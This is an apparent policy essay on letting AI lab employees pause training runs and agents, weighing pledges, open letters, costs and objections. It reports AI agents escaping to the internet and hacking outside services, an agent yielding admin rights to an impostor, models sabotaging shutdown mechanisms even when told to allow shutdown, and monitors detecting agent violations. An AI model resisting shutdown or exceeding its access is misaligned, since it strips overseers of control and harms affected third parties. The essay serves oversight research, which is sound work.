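In a factory, the person at the machine may be able to recognise a danger and have the authority, the means and a reason to stop it. With AI agents, the person best placed to recognise a danger may have neither the authority nor the technical means to stop it. Whoever has the legal authority may lack the means, and the company that profits from the system may have little reason to act. Perez gives the example of an AI agent that lets a connected oven overheat while the only person in the kitchen is a child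 with no account on the system.

A contractor who reads an evaluation's transcripts at an AI lab could be in a similar position. They may be the first to see an agent reach the internet but have permission only to read the logs. Hastings-Woodhouse would address this by connecting whoever notices the problem to someone with access to the controls. It would be important to include contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

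The main reforms Perez proposes would mostly impose duties on companies and give powers to outsiders. Companies would have to maintain a working way to interrupt an agent at each point where it can be halted. Public authorities could order an emergency stop through the computing infrastructure, and regulators and independent evaluators would have an enforceable right to the evidence. These reforms could also make an employee's stop more likely to succeed.

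As an example of a restart, Perez cites the two models Anthropic withdrew because of the Commerce Department's order of June 2026. Access returned in stages, and the public version became available worldwide again only after Anthropic had trained a filter that blocked the demonstrated method of bypassing its safeguards. Most rules on stopping AI systems don't require a fix like this before the systems restart.

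### A pledge to walk out together

In May 2026 an online post, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, proposed that researchers act collectively instead of waiting for a formal right to stop work. Each would promise to stop work on advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. The post does not specify K or N. Researchers could keep the promise by taking unpaid leave, by walking out, or by turning up and working only on safety.

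A website would verify where each person worked. Until the condition was met, it would keep the names secret and publish the number of pledges at each lab, without identifying the lab. The post suggests starting with a survey to find out whether any version would attract enough people. It counts seven labs, including Alibaba and DeepSeek in China.

The condition protects researchers from having to sacrifice their jobs on their own, but it gives a veto to the lab with the fewest worried staff. The post's example of a public tally lists totals of 27, 98 and 125 for three labs. If N were 100, all 250 people would keep working because two labs had fallen short.

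Signing would be risky even before a walkout. The post concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to verify a work email address, so an employer might find out who had signed. A researcher on an H-1B visa who lost the job would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. American labour law might not protect a walkout over a danger to the public.

A walkout of this kind is a mass version of the right to refuse and has the same weakness, because a training run can continue without researchers in the building. A walkout is meant to slow research over several months, and it could do that, but it would not stop agents that were already escaping. Its effect on research may also be shrinking. When a commenter suggested that progress might depend more on computing resources than on researchers, the post's author replied that a walkout would still slow things down, but that researchers may not be able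 to have a major impact for much longer.

### Pacing the Frontier

The open letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, attracted far more support. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed by the next day, according to Fortune (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz's blog reprinted the text (thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*), along with a rough count based on LinkedIn staff numbers. By that count, the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

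They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or ask for a right to halt work.

This makes sense given that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, who have little need for a new right to stop a run. They lack confidence that rivals would stop too, and according to the letter, companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Both companies endorsed the letter. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed, added that democratic processes, not individual labs, should determine the pace of progress. On that view, a company's staff should not be the ones to impose a long pause, though they might still be the right people to call a short one.

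The tools would do little to help a junior researcher stop work that a manager wants to continue. For example, a method of verifying that a foreign data centre has stopped training does not help anyone stop a training run in their own lab.

Nolan reports that some people in the industry thought the letter directly caused the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic. The letter may have made pausing more respectable, but both companies had enough reason to pause without it, because they had just discovered that their models had broken into other people's computers.

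### The price of a pause

As a rough illustration, halting a large run that uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would cost $200,000 an hour. Under the expected-cost rule, a one-hour pause that would prevent a $1 billion loss is justified whenever the chance of that loss is above 1 in 5,000.

| Length of pause | Cost of idle chips | Chance of a $1 billion loss that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
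| 1 hour | $200,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 1 day | $4.8 million | About 1 in 210 |
| 1 week | $33.6 million | About 1 in 30 |
| 2 weeks | $67.2 million | About 1 in 15 |
| 30 days | $144 million | About 1 in 7 |

An engineer with a vague but serious worry might reasonably estimate the risk at more than 1 in 5,000. On these figures, very few worries would justify a month's pause.

The figures hold only if the pause works. If staff have only a one in ten chance of finding and fixing the problem during the hour, the risk has to be above 1 in 500 to justify the pause. The threshold also depends on the size of the loss. For an intrusion that would do $10 million of damage, an hour's pause is worth its cost only if the chance is above 1 in 50.

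The calculation also leaves out work the company has to repeat. If an abrupt stop sends the run back to a copy saved two hours earlier, a one-hour pause loses three hours of computing, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,700. Pausing just after the software saves a copy avoids the repeated work.

Delay could cost more than the chips. If the finished model would earn $10 million a day in profit, and each day's delay loses that profit permanently, a one-day pause costs $14.8 million and the threshold is about 1 in 70. A company can probably absorb a lost hour in a schedule that runs for months, but two lost weeks would be much harder to absorb.

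But a pause could cost less because smaller runs can continue on some of the chips, as they did at OpenAI in August. If three-quarters of the chips in the example could switch to other useful work, a two-week pause would cost about $17 million instead of $67 million. Switching takes time, so it helps more in a long pause than in a short one.

An unnecessary one-hour halt every week would cost $10.4 million a year. A company should accept that cost if giving staff the right to halt work lowers its yearly chance of a $1 billion loss by slightly more than one percentage point. This calculation leaves out what a competitor might do with the time, which is the most serious omission for long pauses.

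### Experts disagree about the danger

AI researchers have no agreed standard like the colour code a deckhand can use to check a sling. Two experts can read the same transcript and disagree about whether it shows anything dangerous. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal for AI developers, describes a survey of 51 experts in which 93 per cent thought labs should pause development if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". Those experts could still have had very different thresholds in mind.

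People may still disagree after a concrete finding. The Commerce Department justified its order against Anthropic's models by citing a demonstrated way to bypass their safeguards. Perez recounts that Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm.

If every researcher can halt a run, the most worried one decides, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. But staff can pause a run briefly without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. They can ask a narrower question, such as whether an agent reached a system it wasn't supposed to, and often answer it within the hour. Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that an organisation's incentives favour whoever makes the less cautious assessment. A right to halt work would partly correct for that.

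Disagreement is a much stronger objection to a long pause than to a short one. Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to present the board with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, before they resume training, but accepts in the same report that nobody can build a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. If every halt required a safety case, one engineer's worry could stop a training run for years. The requirement should apply only after reviewers have found some evidence for the worry.

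A federal judge blocked the government's first moratorium on deepwater drilling after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, calling it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters." He objected that it treated every rig as equally dangerous. The ruling changed little in practice because the government soon issued another moratorium to the same effect. But the judge's complaint was reasonable, and anyone who wants to extend a pause at an AI lab should have to produce evidence about that particular run.

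### False stops and sabotage

An employee could halt a run out of spite or to help a competitor. Hastings-Woodhouse takes this risk seriously but replies that a saboteur could stop the run for only an hour, because a longer halt would need a senior person's approval.

The required report also identifies whoever called the halt, whereas Perez notes that it may be impossible to find out who pressed the stop button on an escalator. An AI employee who called a baseless halt every working day for a month would cost the company about $4 million on the illustrative figures, but managers would know who was responsible after the first hour. They could then require a second person's support for any further halt on the same grounds. An insider who wanted to do serious damage could probably find a more harmful method than a halt, which would identify them.

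Employees who fear for their jobs may not call a halt if they will be identified, and OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October will not have reassured them. For less urgent disagreements, Hastings-Woodhouse would let a representative present the case so the employee can stay anonymous. An emergency halt could offer partial anonymity if the contact person checked the employee's identity but did not share it with their manager.

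Impostors are a newer problem. In a case Perez cites, an AI agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed its administrator privileges to a stranger who had only changed a display name to match the owner's. A company therefore has to check who is ordering a stop, and should check even more carefully who is ordering a restart. A fake order to restart could release something that staff had good reason to contain, whereas a fake order to stop usually wastes an hour.

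This objection is weak against a one-hour pause. It would be decisive if one employee could impose a month-long pause, but none of these proposals would allow that.

### Hazards with no clear moment to stop

Danger on a rig usually shows at a particular moment, such as when the load swings or the gauge moves. But an AI model can become more dangerous gradually over weeks of training, and an agent can go wrong through a series of small steps that each look sensible. Perez describes an ordinary AI assistant that drifts beyond its task this way, with no single step that would justify a stop.

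Software may notice such a pattern sooner than people do. In a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori that Perez cites, a simple monitor detected about 95 per cent of agents' violations, on average nearly four steps ahead. The result covers an agent's next few actions, so it does not show that anyone can detect a slow change across a whole training run.

For slow changes, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes fixed checks. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders about every quarter, each time the effective computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list drawn up in advance. A supermajority of the board would have to approve each major step, such as starting a training run, using the model internally or giving it access to new systems. The threshold for a report would be well below the threshold for a pause, leaving time to act.

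An hour's pause does little about a hazard like this, because nobody knows when to call one and the problem will still be there when the hour is over. But this objection does not apply to longer pauses, and may even support them. Anthropic needed about a month to review the flawed training environments that had built up by April. It would help here if staff could bring forward the next scheduled check, so that someone who notices a trend does not have to wait until the end of the quarter.

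### Systems that act faster than people

If an employee needs five minutes to notice a problem and reach the contact person, an agent that takes one action a second will have taken 300 actions by then, and 1,200 such agents will have taken 360,000. Perez gives the example of an agent that sells off an investor's holdings faster than the investor can read the confirmations, where stopping the agent afterwards does not reverse the sales.

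O'Brien and colleagues recommend automatic responses for harms that cannot be undone, such as a model telling someone how to make a dangerous pathogen or someone copying the model to an outside computer. They would still keep a manual trigger, because the people who set the automatic limits will not think of everything.

Unlike a crane, a capable AI system may also try to disable the mechanism that stops it. Schlatter and colleagues, whose experiments Perez summarises, ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models, and some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish a task. These models did so even when told to allow the shutdown. In more realistic scenarios, avoiding shutdown was one of the less common motives for misbehaviour, at about 16 per cent, but that is still too often to rely on the model's cooperation. The stop therefore has to work through something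 the model cannot change, such as the credentials or network connection it depends on.

Speed is a strong reason not to make a human-called pause the main safeguard. It is a weaker reason not to have one at all, because many dangers develop more slowly than a single attack. At OpenAI, about six weeks passed between the first sign of disallowed internet access and the attack on Hugging Face. An hour's pause at any point in those weeks could have been early enough if staff had used it to investigate properly. The objection hardly applies to long pauses, which begin after someone has already stopped the system.

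### Work that moves elsewhere

Unlike a halted crane lift, a halted AI experiment might continue elsewhere if a manager restarts it on a different cluster or a colleague is already running a copy. Hastings-Woodhouse calls pausing a single training run technically uncomplicated. That may be true of one run whose location everyone knows, but OpenAI needed ten days to find and stop every copy of the models involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

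The agents had also gone well beyond OpenAI's own computers, hacking four services besides Hugging Face, according to Fortune. Stopping a run does not remove an intruder's access to such systems, so whoever stops it also has to find what the agents left behind.

A good rule would apply the halt to the model and the experiment, wherever they run. This closely resembles the United Steelworkers' demand that managers not be allowed to give a refused job to a more willing worker. Without such a rule, a manager who disagrees with the halt could run the experiment elsewhere. This is mainly a problem for short pauses, because an hour may be too little time for anyone to notice.

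Competition between companies makes long halts harder. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs to players in a game where all would do better by cooperating, but each has a reason not to. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed "Pacing the Frontier", wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop alone. Hastings-Woodhouse avoids the problem by assuming a single government project with no American competitors. A private lab that copied the plan would still have competitors.

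How much ground a lab would lose to rivals depends heavily on the length of the pause. A commenter on the May pledge estimated that the less trustworthy labs were two to five months behind the leaders. If so, a two-week pause would use up about 9 to 23 per cent of the lead. A one-hour pause would use up less than 0.1 per cent, so competition is a very poor reason to deny an employee a pause of that length.

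Companies could also agree to pause together. In its charter, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to assist it instead. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that when one developer's model is found to have dangerous capabilities, other developers pause too. Competition law is an obstacle, since regulators may object when rivals agree to hold back their products.

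OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training within weeks of each other in 2026, apparently without any agreement, so competition evidently does not rule out a pause of a few weeks. But each company had a serious incident of its own to deal with, and neither paused only as a precaution.

### Staff whose pay depends on continuing

An AI researcher who stops a run may be reducing the value of their own shares, whereas a rig worker who stops a dangerous lift may be saving their own life. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a company that suddenly paused its most advanced work could face a revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023, when staff threatened to leave together after the board dismissed Sam Altman. The researchers who build the most capable models have high status and long-standing connections. If they joined a rival, they would take their knowledge with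 them, and the pause might then speed up a less careful company.

This objection applies almost entirely to long pauses. A researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $200,000 if a long pause reduced their value by a tenth. An hour's pause would normally have no visible effect on the share price, though it might still be awkward just before a major release or a share sale, when colleagues have the most to lose from bad news. According to Nolan, both OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of about a trillion dollars when they paused training.

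*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* suggests that companies warn staff when a pause becomes likely, keep an up-to-date plan for reassigning them, and offer paid leave to those who are unhappy. Readers of the post added that companies could pay people mainly in cash and give each employee a "pause role", a second job to move into if the main one stops. One reader pointed out that software companies often move people between very different teams, and that those who maintain servers could carry on much as before. The same reader thought reorganising a company's biggest teams would be unusual but possible.

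These measures would be expensive, and they may not retain the researchers whom rivals want most. International Business Times reports that some of these researchers receive favourable vesting terms, the conditions under which their shares become fully theirs, which could make it cheaper to leave. Paid leave also has little appeal for someone who wants to keep building models and has an offer from a company that has not paused.
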